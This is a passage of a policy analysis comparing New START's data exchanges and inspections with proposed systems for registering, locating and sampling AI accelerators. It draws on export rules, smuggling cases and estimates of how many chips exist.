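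### What the sceptics get right

One sceptical view is that satellites can detect any militarily significant change. The record partly supports this. Almost two years after the last notification, the State Department still had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach. The Federation of American Scientists, which regrets the loss of the treaty, points out that even the suspicion of a small excess in 2024 came from satellites and other national means rather than from inspectors. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed a future agreement that would use satellites to count launchers and bombers, without inspectors.

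A large build-up would also be hard to hide. Crews would have to open many silos and bring submarines into port to load warheads, and some of that work should be visible. But this view has been tested only briefly. In assessing 2024, American analysts drew on twelve years of New START data, much of it about missiles and bases that had not changed. That data will become less useful each year as Russia replaces its remaining older missiles.

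Schneider (2023), in *The Death of the New START Treaty*, takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that satellites cannot reveal how many warheads are on a missile, so the State Department could not have ruled out that Russia had secretly added some. He also argues that the verification regime was already gone before Putin's suspension, apart from the ban on interfering with satellites and a limited ban on concealment.

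Schneider is right that satellites are a poor way to count warheads, and that by 2023 nobody had checked a Russian declaration on site for almost three years. But the treaty was still providing substantial data in 2022, when Russia supplied both of its full databases and Washington received 891 notifications. The State Department used the September 2022 warhead total as the starting point for its later judgements. If satellites are as limited as Schneider says, that total was all the more valuable, even unchecked.

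*No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's decision not to extend the treaty. Its case is stronger against Putin's offer for the year after the treaty expired. That offer covered only the limits, so the United States would have had no better view of Russian warheads than before. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States rejected the offer, and called New START a "bad deal". The best argument for accepting was that a promise not to add warheads might still restrain Russia, which concerns limits rather than information.

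Others doubt that the end of the treaty will change much soon. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that an immediate arms race is unlikely, because both countries are confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. It gives more weight to the loss of regular contact between officials, which helped each side understand what the other cared about. The State Department's annual findings of no strategic imbalance fit the milder view.

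Nothing public since February 2026 contradicts this, but ten months is too short to tell. The Russian government indicated that it would keep to the old limits for now, and even if it had begun adding warheads to its ICBMs the day the treaty expired, it would still have years of work left.

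## What has been proposed or built so far to track AI accelerators?

No treaty limits AI accelerators, so no government owes another a list of them. But some researchers want a way to check compliance with a future agreement on AI, and the United States wants to keep its best chips out of China. Both aims require knowing who has the chips and where they are.

The researchers start with chips because data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI, are easy to copy and hide. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips, and the computing power used for it has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The board adds that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

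Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list more bottlenecks in the notes to a draft treaty that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Probably only two or three plants can run the process that makes most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A secret plant for advanced chips would therefore be much harder to build than a secret missile plant. But a count that started at TSMC would miss China's own accelerators, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes.

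### Directories and registries

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed one of the earliest detailed schemes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm which training run produced the snapshot. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, much as New START's inspectors counted the warheads on one missile at a time.

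Shavit proposed that the verifying government or agency keep a directory of chip owners, starting from what the factories produce, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about. The directory is meant to stop anyone from quietly building up a large untracked stock. It is an inventory, like START I's opening declaration, but it would need an update whenever a chip changed hands.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that governments could reduce the problems of verifying large-scale AI development to a level that nuclear verifiers had managed before, but only if they prepared. They would need an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing companies' secrets. They should also set up an incomplete system early, so that they already had the legal powers and precedents when they wanted to close its gaps. START I's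 negotiators had that advantage because of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Other researchers have proposed a chip registry, a database recording who holds which accelerators and where. Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird (2023), in *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, suggested that the American government could use one to choose random samples of exported chips and check that the buyers still had them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched an international version. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and each chip might carry a unique identifier. The registry would show how much computing power each country and company held at any time.

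Of these ideas, the international registry is the closest to START's notification stream. However, it would record sales, whereas START's messages reported movements because missiles rarely changed owner. The registry would therefore miss a cloud company shipping thousands of chips from its data centre in one country to its data centre in another.

### Proposals for international agreements

The UN board's main proposal is that developers notify their own government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company providing the computing power would check that the developer had done so before granting access. At first, the rule would apply only to large training runs. This resembles the 1988 agreement on missile launches more than START's movement rules, since the developer would be announcing what it is about to do with the equipment.

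The board also lists the total number of AI chips in use, and their location, among the things governments could verify. It doesn't describe a notification for when a chip moves. It warns that developers could get around checks on shipments or location by renting computing power in another country.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on what chips compute. In one of their schemes, data centres would contain special verification hardware, and the states would jointly verify a separate data centre that could check computations without revealing private data. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

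They also conservatively assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, verifiers would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and a registry that left out small owners would have a serious gap.

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty goes furthest in tracking the chips themselves. An international agency would monitor production, and the notes suggest starting with memory, the main processor, packaging, testing and server assembly. Sales within the treaty's member states would have a "presumption of approval", which implies that sellers would have to request approval first. Sales to other states would be illegal.

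The notes also consider what would happen if a country left the agreement. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a country that had only bought them would soon lose its advantage, while one with its own chip industry would keep it. The draft is therefore stricter about selling chipmaking machines than about selling chips. New START did not need this distinction because both parties already made their own missiles.

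| Proposal | Who receives the data | What triggers a report | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | The verifying government or agency | A new chip or a new owner | Inventory |
| Sastry and colleagues' registry | An international registry | Any transfer by a maker, seller or reseller | Transfer notifications |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | The developer's government or an international body | A plan to train a highly capable model | Advance notice of training |
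| Harack and colleagues | The states in the agreement | Computing in a data centre | Checks on what chips compute |
| *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty | An international agency | Each stage of production; a proposed sale | Production monitoring and approval of sales |

### What exporters already report

American export licensing is the largest existing source of official data on where accelerators go. Before a company ships controlled chips, it has to tell the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and BIS can forbid the shipment. START I required similar information before a mobile launcher moved to another base, but the other side could not forbid the move.

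In October 2023 BIS created a licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, that let sellers send certain less powerful chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object within 25 days.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its licensing requirements for advanced chips. According to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the reporting requirements are met. Whoever exports or transfers the chips must do the reporting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies also need a licence for transfers within the five countries, so the rule covers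 some movements that never cross a border.

The same rule covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips. An owner needs a licence to start selling a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, even if the chips arrived legally years ago. The threshold is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centres that were already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

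Other governments collect some data too. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, and its trade ministry told companies to give at least 30 days' notice. START I set the same notice period for sending weapons to a new facility.

A licence records where a chip is supposed to go. BIS relies on visits by its officers and on the companies to check whether the chip is still there. Nvidia, for example, sends staff to some customers' sites after delivery.

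### Evidence of smuggling

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips that they thought might be going to China. Some devices were in the packaging and others were inside the servers. The devices gave investigators evidence that, like a satellite photograph of a missile, didn't depend on the owner's honesty, but only for the few shipments they had chosen.

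Prosecutors have brought several cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced one involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), citing an NBC report. If a server with eight accelerators costs $300,000 to $500,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 40,000 to 67,000 accelerators. The charges are allegations, and the $2.5 billion may include other equipment.

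Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) made the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China, in a report for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months despite the controls.

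All these figures depend on the cases that someone noticed. Court records leave out smugglers who were never caught, and several dealers may advertise the same chips. Inspections eventually corrected some American estimates of Soviet weapons production, but nobody has yet had a similar chance to check the smuggling figures.

Few people still dispute that AI chips are being smuggled. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them. On 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, as Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

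### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help detect diverted chips. As of 5 December 2026 it is not law, but it may soon become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The final text of the defence bill is not yet public.

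In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act that would require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, or moves to or within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would help verify whether someone has diverted the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement.

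The mechanism could be a location check using signals from the chip, but periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would also qualify, so it need not be in the chip, despite its name. If Commerce chose only audits or inventories, the law would produce something like CFE's yearly lists, with no notification when a chip moved.

Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, which would let an owner borrow chips or hide a shortage before the auditors came. Commerce could write rules for short-notice inspections like New START's, but the House text does not require it to.

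The bill as introduced in 2025 included one kind of notification, which would require licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. This is closer to START I's rule on accidents than to its movement notices, because a planned and lawful move would not trigger a report.

The industry has disagreed about whether the tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has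 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop location-tracking technology, so they also have an interest in the outcome.

### Checking a chip's location

Location verification usually works by timing. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if *v* is that speed and *t* is the time for the round trip:

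$$\text{distance to the chip} \le \frac{v \times t}{2}$$

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. The owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The main way to cheat would be to extract the chip's key and use it in a computer in a permitted country.

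Real networks are slower than the formula assumes because cables don't run straight and equipment adds delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another news site. That is enough to tell Singapore from China but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a strait. The method also can't show who is renting the chip.

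Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, already in use, infers a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the software. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and let customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits.

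This is a small share of the world's accelerators. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit.

The software is free, and Nvidia has published the code for the part that runs on customers' servers. But only chips in Nvidia's two newest families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can prove their identity with a signed message, according to Converge Digest. The software can monitor chips in the older Hopper family, which includes the H100, but can't get this proof from them.

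Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with customers in Malaysia, said his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if doing so helped his customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). He also worried that the new licensing rules would slow business with honest buyers.

Fleet Intelligence records where a chip appears to be while it is running. It does not require the owner to announce a move, and a chip in a crate can't respond to a signal. A stolen chip, a broken one and one on its way to a new data centre would all look the same until the owner explained why the chip had stopped responding. Under START I, the parties gave that explanation in movement notifications.

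### Between governments

No two governments are publicly known to exchange inventories of AI accelerators or notifications of their movements. Companies send the data described here to their own government or the US government, though Nvidia's data goes first to its customers.

Governments do share information about particular cases. After Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over server sales, its home affairs minister said Singapore had asked American and Malaysian authorities to help find out what was in the servers and where they had gone.

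For a treaty on AI, the most important data exchange would be between the United States and China, but American tracking has so far made China more suspicious. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". A year later, when senators moved to put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill, Beijing called the American chip measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

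## Could item-by-item notification scale from hundreds of launchers to millions of accelerators?

New START covered about 1,560 launchers and bombers in its later years. There are now roughly 30 million AI accelerators, nearly 20,000 times as many. Sending and storing notifications for all of them would be easy, because the messages are short and computers can read them. Finding out why some were wrong would take much more work. If only 1 percent of the chips went missing, those 300,000 or so would still be enough to train a powerful model.

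### How many accelerators there are

Chip companies don't consistently publish how many accelerators they sell. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates sales from company accounts, prices and analysts' reports. Its quarterly estimates from 2022 to late 2025 add up to about 20.7 million chips.

That sum is already out of date in one respect. In March 2026 the institute cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, because it had begun using sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed. With that correction the total is 19.6 million:

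| Designer | Estimated chips sold by late 2025 | Figures start in |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million | Early 2022 |
| Google | 5.7 million | Late 2022 |
| Amazon | 2.4 million | 2024 |
| Huawei | 1.3 million | 2024 |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 2024 |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110 percent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI assumes a price of $43,000 for Nvidia's best chip of 2025. At that price, if 80 percent of the revenue came from chips, Nvidia sold about 2 million in the quarter, up from about 1 million in the third quarter of 2025.

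If all the designers together sold at least 10 million chips in 2026 and owners scrapped few old ones, the world has about 30 million. That estimate could be wrong by several million, because most of the ranges for particular chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two.

Even companies' own shipment figures can be misread. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so customers had received 3 million chips. A treaty would have to define what counts as one accelerator, much as START I counted a missile's first stage as the whole missile.

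Epoch AI's model puts the Blackwell total at 2.54 million, about 460,000 below Nvidia's figure, even though Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales with more confidence than any other company's. If a government left 460,000 chips out of its opening declaration, outside estimates like these probably couldn't reveal the omission.

The chips come in groups, which could make them easier to track. Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Hopper, usually come eight to a server, so the 4 million sold outside China would fill about 500,000 servers. Most Blackwell chips come in racks of 72, so 3 million of them would fill about 42,000 racks. In mid-2025 Nvidia was delivering more than 1,000 racks a week, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*.

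Racks are installed at sites of very different sizes. One of the largest, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### A message every second

New START produced roughly 1.3 messages a year for each launcher or bomber, a slightly inflated rate. As a crude measure, it gives these volumes for accelerators:

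| Messages a day, if each notification covers | 10 million chips (late 2024) | 30 million chips (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 36,000 | 107,000 |
| A server of 8 chips | 4,500 | 13,400 |
| A rack of 72 chips | 500 | 1,500 |

At one message per chip, 30 million accelerators would produce 39 million messages a year, slightly more than one every second.

Missiles and chips have different life cycles, so the treaty rate might not apply to chips. As a rough check, suppose a chip's owners report when it leaves the factory, reaches the server manufacturer and arrives at a data centre. Ten million new chips a year would then produce 30 million messages. Suppose also that 5 percent of the 30 million existing chips move, break or are scrapped each year, with two messages for each. That would add 3 million messages, for a total of 33 million. This is close to the treaty-based figure, but about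 nine-tenths of the messages would be about deliveries of new chips, whereas most missiles under New START had been in service for years.

Old chips will account for a growing share of notifications. Accelerators typically last three to six years, and sales rose from about 2 million in 2023 to about 8 million in 2024, though part of the increase came from Epoch AI adding three companies to its count. The 2024 chips will start reaching the end of their lives in 2027. Owners may then report scrapping millions of chips each year, and someone would have to verify those reports.

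Computers could easily handle 107,000 messages a day. At one kilobyte each, a year of them would take up 39 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Officers at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could translate every message by hand because only five or six came in a day. At the higher volume, software would have to read the messages and pass on to staff only those that didn't match the database. New START's numbered formats would suit this well because they have a fixed field for each fact.

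### Explaining what doesn't match

The amount of work for people depends on how many records are wrong. Governments make mistakes even when they count very large weapons. The error in Russia's launcher total for March 2014 was about one in 900. If one record in a thousand were wrong in a list of 30 million accelerators, 30,000 chips would be missing, in the wrong place or on the list twice.

An office of about 18 full-time staff could clear 30,000 errors in a year if each took an hour to explain, and an office of about 140 could if each took a day. The companies that own the chips would have to supply most of the explanations, and it would help that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

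The governments' own procedures would be harder to scale. START I's commission reached fewer than four agreements a year, and each side could treat a single unexplained missile as serious. Two governments that sent each other 30,000 queries a year would have to agree in advance which kinds to ignore, and anyone diverting chips would then try to make the loss look like one of those kinds.

Delays between sale and use would probably cause the most trouble. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip designer records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server builder rather than the company that will run the chip. Installation then takes weeks or months. By the end of 2025, companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million H100s. Only about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then if chips took three months to go into service, and about 12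 million were running if they took six.

So between a fifth and two-fifths of the world's AI computing power may have been in crates, warehouses or half-built data centres, for ordinary reasons. New START gave a missile 30 days to complete a journey. If 10 million accelerators were shipped each year, about 820,000 would be in transit at any moment if each took 30 days to arrive, and about 2.5 million if each took 90. A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check, so until it arrived the other side would have only the owner's word and the arrival notification due at the end.

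A shorter deadline would help more than extra messages. If owners had to report the arrival of every consignment within, say, ten days, software could flag a late one immediately. But they would have to report arrivals at warehouses as well as at data centres, or the long wait for installation would cause many false alarms.

### Chip, rack, shipment or site

A treaty could cut the number of messages by counting something larger than a chip, as the CFE Treaty did with its military units. But the larger the unit, the more chips could leave without anyone having to report them.

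The table compares four choices for 30 million chips. It assumes that the chips are all in 72-chip racks and spread over 5,000 sites, an average of 6,000 per site. The number of sites is invented. Each of the 10 million new chips makes two journeys a year, in shipments that average 1,000 chips. Each shipment needs one message at departure and another on arrival, but shipments of fewer than 100 chips need none. Sites also report when their holdings change by 10 percent or more, as under the CFE Treaty. The world's stock of chips grew by about half in the past year, and at that rate an average site would cross the threshold about four times a year.

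| What a notification covers | Messages a year | Messages a day | Chips that could leave without a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 39 million | 107,000 | None |
| Rack | 540,000 | 1,500 | 417,000, if one chip leaves each rack |
| Shipment of 100 chips or more | 40,000 | 110 | 495,000 each time every site sends out a box of 99 |
| Site, with a 10 percent threshold | 20,000 | 55 | Almost 3 million, if every site loses just under 10 percent |

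The last column is a worst case, since it would take thousands of owners acting together, or a government directing them. The loss would also last only until the next full data exchange, if owners reported honestly then. But a single owner could still move many chips without notification. Under the site rule, a data centre with 300,000 chips could ship out 29,999 of them without sending a message. Under the shipment rule, a site could send away 99 chips every day, or about 36,000 a year, without reporting them.

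A percentage trigger works badly for accelerators because sites differ so much in size. CFE's brigades were roughly alike, so 10 percent of one meant about five tanks. For accelerators, 10 percent might mean 50 chips at a university and 30,000 at Colossus 1. A fixed number of chips would be a better trigger, along with a second one based on each owner's total across all its sites, to catch small removals spread over many sites, which CFE's unit-by-unit rule missed.

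The threshold would also have to measure computing power, not just the number of chips. If a data centre replaced its A100s, Nvidia's main chip before the H100, with the same number of B300s, the chip count would stay the same even though each B300 has about eight times the computing power of an A100. The American rule on remote access already limits total performance, to the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

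Exempting small sites would avoid many messages about few chips, but it could leave a large total unreported. If the cut-off were 1,000 chips, 300 sites with 999 chips each would hold about 300,000 accelerators and report none of them. The risk depends on whether developers can train one model efficiently across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. If they can't, scattered chips would be much less useful for training a leading model, and an exemption would be safer.

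Sending one message per rack looks like the best compromise. A message for every chip adds little if 72 of them travel together, and a message for each site leaves too much out. But someone could remove chips from a rack, so each rack's record would have to list its chips' serial numbers. Each site could then send a monthly list of the chips it had replaced. For 5,000 sites, that would add 60,000 messages a year and bring the total to about 600,000, or 1,650 a day.

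In practice the number of records would be higher for some years, because many older chips are in servers of eight. If half of the 30 million chips were in such servers and half in 72-chip racks, there would be about 2.1 million records instead of 417,000, and about 7,400 messages a day before the monthly lists. Computers could still handle that easily. If one record in a thousand were wrong, grouping would also reduce the number of queries from 30,000 to about 2,100, although each wrong record could cover up to 72 chips.

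### How many chips to check

Inspectors could not look at 30 million accelerators, and they would not need to. As with New START's warhead checks, the chance of finding a false entry hardly depends on the length of the list. If *f* is the share of false entries, the number of random checks *n* that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss every false entry is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. About 300 checks would therefore have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry if 1 percent were false, and about 3,000 would if 0.1 percent were, whether the list had 10 million chips or 30 million.

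But a share of a large number is still a large number. A developer who wants to train a model secretly needs a certain quantity of chips, not a certain percentage of the world's supply. If *N* is the number of chips on the list and *h* is the number with false entries, the formula becomes:

$$n \approx \frac{3N}{h}$$

In late 2024, when there were about 10 million accelerators, inspectors would have needed 300 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting that 100,000 were missing. They would now need 900, because the number of checks needed to detect the same number of missing chips grows in proportion to the total stock.

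How much could missing chips train? An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers often use for training. Suppose a developer gets a third of that from each chip and runs them for 90 days. The table shows the result for H100s:

| Share of false entries | Missing chips, out of 30 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Operations in 90 days |
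|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 300 | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | 3,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 30,000 | 8 × 10²⁴ |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In three months, 30,000 missing H100s could train a model using about eight times that many operations, while about 3,000 could train one just below the threshold.

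OpenAI's entire computing power was equivalent to 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4. It had about four times as much a year later, and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. So 300,000 missing H100s would be less than a leading developer has today, but close to what the leading one had two years ago.

The missing chips might well be better than H100s. A B300 has about 2.5 times the computing power, so 300,000 of them would equal about 760,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI estimates the AI company xAI had in total at the end of 2025. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. Harack and colleagues assume that this progress may be rapid. If it is, each year a smaller number of missing chips would be enough to matter, and finding them would take more checks.

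Three hundred checks a year is far more than the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed. Most chips are at big sites, though, so inspectors visiting a random sample could check several on one trip. Checking chips that sit together reduces travel but weakens the statistics, because if an owner has removed whole racks, reading all 72 serial numbers in one rack is little better than reading one.

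Remote checks would cost much less. Nvidia's tracking software already collects signed proof of identity from Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a computer could query 30,000 random ones in minutes, and inspectors could visit only those that didn't return valid proof. Hopper chips can also produce this proof, but the software doesn't collect it. Inspectors would still have to check in person a share of the chips that were switched off, in transit or unable to produce the proof.

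Accidental errors in the registry would make inspection results harder to interpret. If one entry in a thousand were wrong by accident, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one error even if nobody had cheated. At 30,000 checks, inspectors looking for 3,000 hidden chips would expect to find three of them among about 30 accidental errors, and would have to investigate all 33 to tell them apart. Correcting the registry's records would therefore help inspectors detect smaller numbers of hidden chips.

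Sampling from the list can't find chips that were never on it, such as the 140,000 or so that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024. That is more than 1 percent of all the accelerators sold by the end of that year. To catch these, inspectors would have to pick chips at a site and look up their serial numbers in the registry. That would expose unlisted chips, but only in buildings the inspectors could enter.

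## Which parts of the treaty model fit AI accelerators, and which do not?

A system like START I for accelerators would need an initial list, identifiers, movement notifications and factory checks, along with satellites and inspectors to catch false reports. Some of these would work better for chips than they did for missiles, and others would hardly work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest copy of START I for chips. It proposes that governments halt progress towards AI that outperforms people at every mental task, and its chip rules closely resemble those in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. A technical body, under a council led by the United States and China, would track every linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025).

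| Rule | START I | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Opening list | Within 30 days of entry into force | Within 120 days |
| Full update | Every six months | Every 90 days |
| Identifiers | Serial numbers of missiles for mobile launchers | Serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available |
| Notice of a move | 24 hours before a mobile launcher relocated; 48 hours after a non-deployed missile arrived | 14 days before any transfer, which the body must approve |
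| Scrapping | 30 days' notice | Chips count as working until the body certifies their destruction |
| Emergency | A side could suspend its messages | Owners may move chips first and report as soon as practicable |

The arms treaties had nothing like the draft's approval rule. Under that rule, a cloud company would have to wait two weeks for permission to bring in a replacement rack from another site, unless the body exempted repairs.

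### Counting at the factory

Chip production fits the treaty model well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the supply chain is so narrow that governments could halt production if monitoring failed.

The main objection to the treaty model is that a chip is much harder to recognise than a missile. American monitors at Votkinsk only had to watch for anything large enough to be a missile. A plant that makes AI chips may also make phone processors, and the boxes look alike. Scher and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell a chip's function from its outward appearance, but argue that its large memory and specialised circuits distinguish an AI chip from others. An inspector could therefore count AI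 chips on the packaging line but not at the gate.

Governments would have to let inspectors inside the plants or rely on the plants' own records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) suggests comparing those records with customs papers and large buyers' purchase data. Missiles left no comparable commercial records for the other side to check.

Taiwan poses a political difficulty because most advanced chips are made there and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without joining as a state. Beijing would have to tolerate that arrangement, and Taiwan would have to admit inspectors whose reports went to Beijing.

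### Stickers and signatures

Serial numbers like those on START I's missiles are easy to fake on servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server company Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers.

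Accelerators have a better identifier than missiles did. Many can sign a message with a built-in secret key, which a replica can't do. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking printed numbers as a first screen, then using the key to verify the identity of a chip that is switched on.

That works only while the key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has a key but doubt that it would stay secret from a determined government with the chip in its laboratory. Designing more secure chips would take at least two years. A cheaper option might be to seal existing chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate security processor, but that would require finding the chips and getting physical access to them.

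Avellar and Grunewald also propose a check that would have been impractical for missiles. An agency would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had been moved to another country would probably miss the deadline. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and under a reciprocal treaty with China, American companies would have to hand chips to Chinese diplomats. A neutral collection point might be easier to accept.

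### Machines that stay put

START I let mobile launchers drive around their deployment areas without notification, so a launcher's absence from its shed was weak evidence of a violation. An installed accelerator needs power, cooling and a network connection, and usually stays in place until it fails or its owner replaces it. If it stops responding or turns up elsewhere, that calls for an explanation.

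A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 Nvidia accelerators a year. At that rate, owners of 30 million accelerators would replace about 135,000 a year, or 370 a day. This evidence is thin because it comes from one research centre and leaves out sales and moves between sites. Even so, there might be few enough unexplained absences for software to sort and staff to investigate.

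Movement notifications would be most useful before chips are installed, when location verification doesn't work. The United States already collects similar information. Exporters must file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country, and foreign data centres with special American approval to receive chips must keep inventory logs and report every six months, the same interval as START I's data exchange.

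These records still have large gaps. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export filings show how much a company has shipped to a place over time, but not how much is there now. Many chips also pass through distributors to small resellers around the world, and tracing them abroad may be impractical without help from foreign governments. A treaty could provide that help by requiring each government to collect notifications from its own companies.

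### Chips that nobody declared

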